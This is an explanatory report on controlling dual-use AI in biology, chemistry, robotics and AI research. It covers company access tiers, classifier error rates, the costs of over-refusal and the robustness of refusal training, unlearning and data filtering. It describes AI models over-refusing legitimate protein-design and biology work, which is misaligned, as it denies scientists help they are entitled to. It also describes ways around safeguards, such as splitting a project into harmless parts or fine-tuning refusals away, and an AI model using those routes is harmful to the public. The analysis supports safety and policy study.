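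According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a scientist who leads a university laboratory can't get access to GPT-Rosalind just by buying a subscription. If her university has an Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, she asks the university's administrator or its OpenAI representative. If not, she applies through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which accepts laboratories at US universities. The head of the laboratory has to apply, so a postdoc would need to ask her to do it. Another laboratory's approval doesn't cover hers, even if it is in the same building.

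An application through the university would take more paperwork. The person applying must have authority to represent the organisation, and must describe the research and how the staff would use the model. During the trial phase, OpenAI's *Request access* form asked for evidence of three things:

- legitimate research with a clear public benefit
- good governance, including a named person responsible for safety and a way to report misconduct
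- security that limits access to people with an approved need

The applicant also had to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. The system card mentions compliance screening to catch fraudulent or unsuitable applicants.

OpenAI then decides which tier the applicant qualifies for. Dr Reyes might get Discovery, which would help her interpret protocols and plan experiments. She would need a further review to move up to Research. OpenAI's help page doesn't list which kinds of virology need the higher tier, so she can't be sure in advance which one her work requires. If the university applied, one of its administrators would also have to accept the terms and the price, then switch the model on for each approved person before they could start.

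She may find the model less useful than she hoped. OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, and the only weapons-related test on which it scored below GPT-5.5 was virology troubleshooting. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 will at least discuss her work. She isn't allowed to share her login or offer the model to outsiders through her own website or service. If she changed to a very different project, OpenAI might decide that it fell outside the use it approved and ask her about it.

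If OpenAI turned her down, she would have to follow the instructions in its decision notice. She could apply again, but OpenAI warns that a new application doesn't guarantee approval. The help page mentions no deadline for a decision and no outside body that could reconsider it.

### OpenAI's programme for hacking

OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. AppSec Santa reported that OpenAI tightened the rules on 30 April and limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. Both companies therefore restricted access to a model even though they compete for the same customers.

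The highest level is now called Daybreak Red. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6-Cyber for investigating flaws, reproducing them in an authorised test environment and checking repairs. An organisation needs both Daybreak Red status and a separate approval to use it. Daybreak Red organisations must make staff sign in through a central system and prove their identity in more than one way. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) reports that the model went first to a select group, with the rest of Daybreak Red to follow. The model costs $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $100 per million that it produces, two and a half times the price of Fable 5.2. A volunteer who maintains free software might struggle to pay that even with approval.

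### How many people do the companies turn away?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people apply to these programmes, how many they approve, or how many legitimate users they refuse. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the checks are too strict, too lax or unfair to particular groups.

OpenAI has published figures for a different programme, which gives researchers in many fields free use of its ordinary models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was reviewing more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places and planned to fill the first 10,000 by lottery. The figures show that demand from academics can exceed what a company is ready to handle, and that OpenAI can publish such numbers. They don't include how many virologists OpenAI rejects, because the programme doesn't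 unlock restricted biology.

Anthropic reported that its August update reduced biology fallbacks, in which safeguards send a request to a weaker model, by about 85% in testing. It has not published the starting rate, so readers can't work out how many harmless requests still go to the weaker model. If the original classifier caught 900 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 135, but if it caught 200, the cut would leave 30. Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways, first as a fall in all biology fallbacks and later as a fall for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

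The cybersecurity figure has a similar problem. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce about 60% fewer false alarms, but it attributes part of the drop to allowing people to search for flaws. That part comes from permitting more requests rather than identifying harmless ones more accurately. Anthropic had acknowledged at the June launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

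There is little public evidence about how small laboratories and independent researchers fare, but the eligibility rules put some of them at a disadvantage. An amateur biologist with no institution has no obvious route to GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI approves organisations and laboratories, not individuals. An independent security researcher is better off, because anyone with an ordinary paid Claude subscription can apply for Defense Access. A start-up with four employees can apply to OpenAI, but may not have a formal system for reporting misconduct or preventing insider threats. OpenAI has removed one obstacle by offering a managed workspace to qualified organisations that have no Enterprise account.

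Access also depends on location. A virologist in Nairobi can't use the Academic Plan, although her university could apply as an institution. For a few weeks last summer, even access to the public model depended on nationality. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, as Quinn reported. Fable 5 became unavailable, and Anthropic apologised to customers. A foreign hospital that relied on the model would have lost access to it. The government then lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to both models by early July, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026).

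### Specialised biology tools and data

Scientists use specialised AI programs to design proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism. Like chatbots, these programs could help with biological weapons. University groups make many of them and publish them for anyone to download.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, has proposed a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. Managed access means that developers decide how freely to share each tool based on what it can do, and check the users of the riskier ones. Most tools could remain open to everyone. But a six-person university group has no department to check identities or watch for misuse, so somebody else would probably have to do it for them.

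NTI and the company Lattice Automation have also built a prototype that records how software generated or changed a genetic sequence. A cryptographic signature protects the record, which travels with the sequence so that a DNA supplier could see where an order's design came from. This would make managed access more useful, because suppliers could look more closely at designs with no record. But people could still order designs made with old tools that keep no records, unless suppliers refused those orders.

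Some biosecurity researchers want to grade access to biological data in the same way, because developers can't easily teach a model something they have no data on. Nearly all data would stay public. A small part, such as measurements of which mutations help a dangerous virus spread, would go only to approved scientists, perhaps on secure computers they could use but not copy from. This would work best for data that nobody has published yet. It would also limit developers who ignore every other safeguard, including those who release their models' weights.

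### Graded release of open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI can control access in these ways only because they keep their models' weights private. A company that publishes a model's weights can't later restrict or revoke a user's access to it. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should still be able to release weights, but only in proportion to how safe they have shown a model to be. It proposes that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and testing methods.

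The argument for allowing some open-weight release is that it lets people study, adapt and run AI without a company's permission. This matters most to people whom the verification programmes leave out. The think tank cites an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of such gains from open-weight AI. Under a graded system, anyone could download a model that could translate and write software but offered little help with weapons. A more dangerous model would stay on its developer's servers until defences improved or someone found a safeguard that would still work after release.

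The test before release has to be much harder than for a hosted model, because fine-tuning can remove a released model's refusals. Users can even weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model for some other purpose. Evaluators would therefore have to test what a model can do after people have altered it, as well as how it behaves at release.

The think tank also gives an early example of how uneven voluntary decisions can be. In 2025, Anthropic applied extra precautions to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability, and anyone could download it. The higher score doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous in biology, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test whether it was.

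### How the programmes differ from central processing

In several ways these programmes do what Choussat asks for. The public gets a very capable model, the dangerous uses are harder to reach, and people with a good reason can apply for more access. Anthropic's arrangement mostly matches the "monitored" part of his phrase, with a classifier that intervenes before the user receives an answer. GPT-Rosalind combines trained refusals with monitoring afterwards. His post leaves open whether a university could obtain abilities that the public cannot, and under these programmes it can.

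The companies have focused their restrictions mostly on biology and cybersecurity, but Choussat's list leaves out cybersecurity and includes robotics and engineering. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2, the public version, as able to design hardware components and operate robots, and its score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between September and November. If Choussat is right about drones, the companies are giving everyone access to capabilities in one of the fields he most wants to control.

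These restrictions are also less strict than Choussat's "cannot" requires. Testers found no critical way around Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards, which is reassuring, but one may still exist. Verified users face fewer safeguards, so the restricted tiers depend on the company judging those users correctly.

The largest difference from central processing is that Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves what to restrict, whom to trust and when to relax the rules, while competing for customers. The US government has a say in some of these decisions, but it doesn't license the models. A company that found the checks too expensive could drop them, and a rival that never adopted them would not be breaking any shared rule. For example, anyone can download Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out five months after Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for selected partners and matches it on some hacking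 tests. Central processing is supposed to prevent such releases, but it could do so only if the authority had power over Moonshot AI in Beijing as well as over the American companies.

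## Can harmless uses of biology, materials science and robotics be separated from weapons work?

Whoever restricts dual-use AI, whether a company or Choussat's central authority, has to decide which requests to refuse, and the request alone often doesn't contain enough information to decide. A student, a vaccine designer and a terrorist could all ask how antibodies recognise a virus, and answering would be dangerous only in the terrorist's case.

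Knowing more about the work doesn't always show whether it is harmless. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. To make live vaccines, scientists have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only that stage of either project could mistake it for weapons work.

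### Checking the user as well as the request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes judging such requests partly by who makes them. Existing safeguards mostly rely on what users write about themselves, and anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher. Identity checks, employer records and government certificates are harder to fake.

The framework has five steps:

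1. Before launch, the developer and experts in the field sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. They choose a check for each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model writes an answer, a classifier decides whether the answer falls into one of the categories.
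4. The system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category.
5. If so, it releases the answer. If not, it withholds the answer and tells the user which check would unlock it. When the classifier is unsure, the system can log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it.

A developer could use this system only to unlock answers that its model currently refuses. Honest users would then lose nothing, because anyone who didn't want to be checked would get the same refusal as before. A developer could also use it to restrict answers that are now freely available, which would be safer but would inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong.

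Wybitul argues that requiring checks for sensitive biology conversations would cause little inconvenience. About 0.85% of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned the biology of pathogens, so checks on all of them would leave more than 99% of conversations unaffected. But the same people would face the checks every day, and a virologist might face them in nearly every conversation. The estimate also leaves out laboratories that use the model through other products, because it comes from matching keywords in conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans.

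Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal and leaves several problems open. Harmless work may need every part of some dangerous knowledge, so no category would contain only the dangerous part. Nobody had tested whether classifiers could sort answers into such categories. A classifier fast enough to check every answer may also be less capable than the model it checks. Training a separate model for each category would avoid this weakness, but a developer might need dozens of them. Some countries don't issue the certificates, so honest researchers there could lose access unless someone approved them individually. The system would also link people's names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

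Checks on credentials also can't rule out a malicious insider such as Bruce Ivins, because they don't reveal what a person intends to do.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose people send a million biology requests a day, of which ten are malicious, each from a different person. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, about the rate of wrongful refusals that Wybitul cites for an existing Anthropic system. On an average day:

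malicious requests caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

honest requests blocked = 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about one flag in 527 is correct. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged a tenth as many honest requests, only one flag in 54 would be correct.

Now suppose the system lets verified users through, and that they made 90% of the wrongly flagged requests. The number of honest requests blocked falls from 5,000 to 500. But if one of the ten malicious users also holds a credential, that person gets through every time, and the classifier still misses 5% of the other nine:

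expected misses = 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45

Without verification, the expected number of misses was 0.5, so it has nearly tripled. Since 4,500 more honest people get their answers each day, the increase may be acceptable if a missed request usually causes no harm, but not if a single success could be catastrophic, as Choussat assumes.

Verification would also reduce the work of reviewing flags. At five minutes per flag, the original number would take 52 reviewers working eight-hour days, while the reduced number would take five or six. A company could keep checking verified users' requests without blocking them, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind, but its reviewers would then have to review the other 4,500 flags too.

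The figure of ten malicious requests a day is invented, and the true number may be much lower. Anthropic reported disrupting only five suspicious biology cases in about nine months, although each may have involved many requests and others may have gone unnoticed. If only one request in the million were malicious, about one flag in 5,264 would be correct.

### Projects split into harmless parts

An attacker can also avoid asking for anything obviously dangerous by dividing a project into ordinary questions and combining the answers himself. This is Wybitul's main reason for withholding borderline answers by default, since an attacker would then need real credentials and not just clever wording.

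A classifier that reads one message at a time can't detect such a project, because the danger lies in the combination. To detect it, a classifier would have to examine everything a user had asked, perhaps over several months. Even then, honest projects contain many of the same parts. If 1% of biologists asked about each of three sensitive topics, and the topics were unrelated, only one in a million would ask about all three, so the combination would be a strong warning. But a virologist who asks about one probably asks about the others too, so the combination may indicate little more than the person's profession.

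Attackers can also spread their questions across several accounts and companies, and take the rest to an open-weight model or a textbook. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts at one company, but no company sees the questions sent to its competitors. A central authority that saw all the traffic to hosted models could connect those questions, which is an advantage over separate company programmes. But it would also have a record of what nearly every scientist was working on, and it still wouldn't see what people asked models on their own computers.

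Splitting a project does require some expertise. A novice can't ask about a step he doesn't know the project needs. Safeguards that stop only plainly dangerous requests may therefore hinder beginners, even if they do little against trained scientists.

### What refusals cost scientists

AI models differ widely in which biology requests they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks. The tasks came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The models refused about 30% of the time overall, but individual refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Whether a scientist gets help may therefore depend more on the choice of model than on the risk of the research.

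The models that refused most were not necessarily the best at telling harmless tasks from high-risk ones. The researchers scored each model by subtracting the share of harmless tasks it refused from the share of high-risk tasks it refused. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting high-risk tasks.

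In a separate test of 15 plainly harmful requests, eight models refused at least 95% of the time, while three refused about 1% of the time. Biologists tired of refusals and attackers can both switch to one of those three. The researchers work for a company that develops AI for science, so they have an interest in fewer refusals, but they also published how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests.

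Refusals are especially disruptive when an AI agent runs a long series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole project. Weidener and colleagues describe an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. Anthropic reduces this disruption by sending blocked requests to a weaker model. But Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that at launch Claude Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

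Some of this over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic's biology classifier has a safety margin, so it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. A narrower margin would block fewer honest users but leave less room for error. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for beneficial research.

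Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked work so that it can narrow its safeguards. It learns much more this way about the harmless work it blocks than about the harmful requests it misses, because attackers don't report that they got through. A company that relied mainly on complaints would tend to loosen its safeguards too far.

None of these figures measures how much research the refusals prevented. Some scientists lose a minute rewording a question, while others may abandon a project. A regulator would need to know how common each outcome is before deciding how many wrongful refusals to accept.

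### Biology

*RefusalBench* also illustrates a problem with control lists. It used official lists to decide which tasks were high-risk, so a simple program that looked up each organism or toxin on those lists could get a perfect score. That program would be much less useful against unlisted dangers.

Biology still gives regulators more to build on than the other fields do. Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, and laboratories follow graded biosafety rules. Research institutions also have a tradition of reviewing dual-use work. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts one such review for biologists who use AI. In this review, an institution identifies possible dangers, weighs them against the benefits, and reconsiders its decision as the project develops.

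This kind of review could supply some of the information that credentials lack. Colleagues who know a laboratory can judge whether an experiment makes sense for its stated purpose, which an AI company would find hard to do from a few messages. An authority could therefore require approval for each project as well as for the person. Amateurs and small companies often have no committee to ask, so the authority would have to provide one.

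Listing dangerous organisms by name is easier than listing dangerous functions. A list can include the bacterium that causes anthrax, but a germ's danger depends on properties such as how easily it spreads, and an unlisted organism could acquire those properties. AI that designs new proteins makes lists less effective, since a new protein isn't on any list. A rule about functions would cover a harmful new protein, but someone would first have to predict what the protein does.

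Wybitul suggests dividing the work on a dangerous organism into smaller pieces of knowledge, such as how to obtain, grow and purify it, and restricting each piece according to how often people use it for harm. This would work best for knowledge that few harmless projects need. It would work less well for growing microbes, because many of the same skills are useful for making medicines and food.

### Chemistry and materials science

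The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists cover both finished weapons and precursors, the chemicals used to make them. Wybitul takes this as evidence that experts can sometimes divide a dangerous project into parts and control them separately.

New compounds can still be missing from the lists. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, which the treaty's lists did not yet include. Member states agreed to add Novichok agents the following year. The treaty already banned any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but an AI classifier that relied on the lists could have missed requests about these agents. AI that invents compounds quickly would make such gaps more common.

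Export controls partly solve this problem for materials science by defining some restricted materials by measurable properties, such as the strength of a metal alloy. Such a rule covers a new alloy as soon as someone makes it, but it also covers harmless uses, since aircraft makers want strong, light alloys too. The authority would still have to check customers, but it could at least say in advance which materials need a check.

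### AI research

Restrictions on AI research could affect most people who write software. Training a model to read X-rays involves many of the same methods and errors as training a powerful language model. The two projects differ mainly in scale and purpose, and an AI helping to fix one file may have no information about either.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained why it had at first hidden Fable 5's limits on such research. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

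A central authority would face the same choice. If it published its restrictions, it might have to block more honest work to keep people from finding ways around them. If it kept them secret, programmers couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from a restriction or from an ordinary mistake.

The scale of an AI project may be easier to check than its content. An authority that counted chips could tell a hospital's X-ray project from an attempt to build a leading language model without reading the programmers' requests. But counting chips would miss people who improve an existing model with much less computing power, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

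### Robotics

Civilian robots and weapons need nearly the same navigation and tracking skills. A drone that films a cyclist has to recognise a person, keep that person in view and avoid trees. A rescue drone has to search for people in unfamiliar places. An attack drone needs these abilities too, and Choussat argues that indiscriminate attacks need little else. A drone's payload and its operator's instructions for what to do on arrival make it a weapon, but the software that follows a person may be the same either way.

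An AI company could refuse to write software that releases a weapon, but most of the skills useful to an attacker would still be available. Restricting those skills would also affect delivery companies, farmers and film crews. Regulators have therefore also looked at restrictions built into machines, which apply regardless of who designed the software.

### No-fly zones built into drones

DJI, the Chinese drone maker, introduced geofencing in 2013. Its drones compared their satellite position with a map and would not take off near places such as airports and prisons. This was about as simple as a built-in restriction can be, because it depended only on the drone's location and not on the pilot's intent. Pilots with a good reason to fly in a restricted area could ask DJI to unlock it, much as verified users now ask AI companies to lift a block.

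DJI's geofencing system was voluntary. After drones came close to aircraft near New York's Kennedy airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but it stalled (Leswing, 2015). DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in parts of Europe in January 2024 and did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). In November 2025 it extended the change to its remaining markets and said it would retire the unlocking service in early 2026. The drones now warn the pilot but no longer refuse to take off (DroneDJ, 2025).

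DJI justified the change by saying that aviation authorities now publish official maps and that the operator bears most of the responsibility for a flight. It also said that drones now broadcast an identifying signal, which helps the authorities find people who break the rules. These arguments are reasonable for careless pilots, but the threat of punishment does little to stop an attacker who builds his own drone or expects to die.

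The change shows that a voluntary restriction lasts only as long as the manufacturer wants to keep it. It doesn't show that geofencing failed, since DJI says it always meant the system to educate pilots, not to enforce the law. Geofencing was also never a complete defence, because it restricted where a drone could fly but not its ability to follow people.

Governments have mostly relied on rules for drone operators. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed letting owners of critical sites apply for legal no-fly areas, which would generally extend 400 feet above the ground and stay within the property's boundaries. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) compares them to a "virtual no trespassing sign".

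China has chosen much broader restrictions. Wei (2026), in *Did the Ukraine war spark China’s ban on most civilian drone flights*, reports that strict new rules have disrupted hobbyists and made it harder for companies to use drones for work such as inspecting power lines. The city of Beijing has gone further and banned people from owning or storing drones, according to TechSpot's *Beijing now bans owning and storing drones* (2026). With a ban, the city doesn't have to separate harmless flights from dangerous ones, but it loses most of the benefits of civilian drones.

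### 3D printers that refuse to make guns

Some American states want 3D printers to detect gun parts and block their printing. This should be easier than detecting weapons work in a conversation with an AI, because a gun part has a definite shape that software can compare with known designs. Even so, the laws are tentative, and no state has such a requirement in force yet.

| State measure | Approach | Status in early December 2026 |
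|---|---|---|
| New York budget law | Blocking technology in printers, if feasible | Signed in May; requirement starts in 2029 at the earliest |
| California AB 2047 | Blocking technology, once an industry standard exists | Became law in September; depends on the standard |
| Washington HB 2321 | Blocking technology from July 2027 | Died in March |
| Washington HB 2320 | Limits based on the user's intent | Signed in March |
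| Colorado HB26-1144 | Ban on printing guns and gun components | Signed in May |

New York's law covers machines that cut material away as well as printers that add it in layers. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), software would have to check every design before the machine made it. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to write the rules. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* reports that the rules would take effect a year after that. If the working group decides that the technology isn't feasible, officials don't have to issue rules until the group decides that it is.

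The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, so that companies can develop the software. The library would itself be dual-use, since someone who stole it could use the designs to make guns. The law therefore requires safeguards on access and forbids companies from passing the files on. An authority that collected examples of dangerous biology to train a classifier would need similar protection, and the consequences would be far worse if that protection failed.

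Earlier versions of California's bill set fixed deadlines and would have banned unapproved printers, initially from March 2029 and, in a later version, from December 2029. The final version depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). State officials will start checking for one by July 2027, and can stop if none exists by July 2029. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, notes that nobody has written the standard yet and that the law exempts existing printers, so their owners could keep using them without the new software.

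Engineers and campaigners disagree about whether software can reliably stop 3D printers from making gun parts. An employee of Physna, which makes shape-comparison software, told Lieb that the method was ready (*Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026). Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, supports the legislation but said "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print them elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that stricter software would block more harmless objects that resemble gun parts, such as pipes and wall hangers. In *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* (2026), Mir also objects that the law builds surveillance into the printers.

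Criminals are rare among users of 3D printers, which causes the same problem as in biology. American police recovered and reported nearly 27,500 privately made guns in 2023, according to Lieb, and there are more than 3 million 3D printers in the world. Even if each gun had come from a different printer, about 99% of printers would have made none of them. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes homemade guns that weren't 3D printed.

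Washington's legislature considered both approaches and passed only the one aimed at people. Its printer-blocking bill, HB 2321, died on 12 March, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and the governor signed HB 2320 twelve days later. NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls HB 2320 a "3D-printing ban". But Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* explains that it depends on the user's intent and has little effect on ordinary printing. Colorado's law also targets the printing of guns, according to Colorado House Democrats' *CO Dems’ Bill to Prohibit 3D Printing of Ghost Guns* (2026). Courts can consider evidence of intent that a printer doesn't have, but usually only after someone has made the gun. That delay may be tolerable for a single gun, but would be far more dangerous for a weapon that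 could kill thousands of people before a court could act.

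## Can a model be made unable to help with weapons?

Choussat's medical researcher has to be unable to help with weapons. This is a stricter condition than refusing, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge and can help anyone who gets past the refusal. A model that never learned the relevant biology can't provide that help unless someone teaches it or it finds the information elsewhere.

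Who holds the weights matters just as much, because a safeguard that works well on a company's servers can fail completely on a downloaded copy of the same model.

### A hosted model that refuses

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned from its main body of text. They collect dangerous and harmless requests, have the model answer them, and grade the answers. Further training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to refuse the dangerous requests and answer the harmless ones. Developers vary the wording of the requests in the hope that the model will learn a general rule and not just memorise the examples.

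Refusal training can leave a model able to help with most harmless work, because the model evaluates each request separately. But the model cannot verify who is asking or why, and people have repeatedly bypassed trained refusals.

Safety classifiers work outside the model. One can stop a request before the model starts answering, and another can cut off the answer partway through. The developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its biology safeguards in August.

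Neither method removes any knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, shows how much ability a model can retain even when it refuses to help. Before the release, SecureBio tested several versions of the same trained model with different safeguards switched on. One test measured whether an AI agent could get past DNA suppliers' screening of orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with full public safeguards refused every request.

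SecureBio also tested a version with the outside classifiers off, leaving only the model's own training to make it refuse. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under these conditions, but this one refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then continued to help. SecureBio thought this substitution reduced the direct risk, but that a user could still apply the help to a harmful case.

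SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November. With classifiers off, the updated model refused every request in the test.

Ordinary users would probably never have noticed the fault, because the classifiers blocked these requests anyway. It would have mattered if a classifier missed such a request, or if OpenAI switched the classifiers off for a trusted customer. OpenAI already lets approved scientists use GPT-Rosalind without real-time blocking.

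A small calculation shows what the second layer is worth. Suppose the classifier misses one disguised request in 100 and the model's own training misses one in 50. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated:

requests that get past both = 1/100 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000

If the model refuses only 2.1% of the time, nearly one request in 100 gets through, about 49 times as many. The benefit of two layers is probably smaller in practice, because a disguise that gets past the classifier may well get past the model too.

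SecureBio found the fault because it could test one layer with the other switched off. Outsiders can't do that with the public product, so they depend on the company to supply special versions early enough for any faults they find to be fixed. SecureBio had less than three weeks between getting access and delivering its final report. The result also suggests that evaluators must repeat the test for every new model, because good behaviour in earlier models didn't carry over to this one.

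Within about a week, OpenAI went from a model that refused almost none of these requests to one that refused all of them. The quick repair is reassuring for a hosted model, but it also shows that refusals are only loosely tied to what a model can do, since there is no sign that the model lost the underlying skill. And a perfect score on one fixed set of requests doesn't establish that the model would refuse every other version of them.

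### The same safeguards after release

A classifier is a separate program, so people who run a downloaded model can leave it out. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy, but it is easy to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make refusal training last and found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo it. A step is one small adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a batch of text.

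EleutherAI's study *Deep Ignorance* cites earlier research that may explain this. That research found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities intact. A little more training can then remove the wrapper. A blog post about *Deep Ignorance* concludes that suppressing knowledge after training is only plausible where users reach a model through a service that its developer monitors.

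Unlearning is an attempt to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model. The developer chooses two collections of text, one on the subject to remove and one on subjects to keep. In one common method, further training scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject and keeps that activity steady for everything else. Unlearning takes little compute because the developer doesn't have to train a new model from scratch.

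Removing knowledge from a trained model this way can look very effective until somebody retrains the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used this method to remove medical knowledge from small language models. The treated models were at first much worse at predicting medical text than models that had never learned medicine, but they recovered far faster with retraining. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), the treated model needed about a thirteenth as much retraining to reach normal performance as the best of the models that had never learned medicine.

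Other unlearning methods have similar problems. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which redirects the model's internal processing of harmful material. It worked well against people who could only send the model requests, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text unrelated to biology.

### A model that never learned

Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so the developer doesn't have to remove the knowledge from the model later. The developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts, and correcting a mistake is expensive because it may mean training the model again.

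O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards but large for public research. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for key terms taken from scientific papers on dual-use biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
2. A classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

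The researchers' strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and compared them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about dual-use biology that are harmless in themselves. They first removed many questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test. On the harder of the two remaining formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering lowered their scores little or not at all on general tests, which included school and college biology.

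The filtered models also resisted retraining much better than any model given safeguards only after training. They remained resistant for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about dual-use biology, more than ten times as long as the other models. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

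Anthropic got a weaker result when it filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, giving their size only as "medium". Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, chemistry, biology, code or prose.

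Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

But that advantage was only 8.7 points to begin with. The test shows that a filter can be selective, but it shows little about a model that would otherwise have a lot of dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore what they had removed.

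They also found that the classifier that did best on their invented test documents made the results slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real training data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones. A regulator that certified filters by testing them on sample documents could likewise approve one that works poorly on real data.

Rathi and Radford tried a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases and keeps the rest of the document. An article about farming might lose one sentence on food poisoning. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

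In the largest models, removing words and phrases from the training data left the model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was far less effective, leaving the model about as good as one trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. The models scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. They became slightly worse at biology but lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

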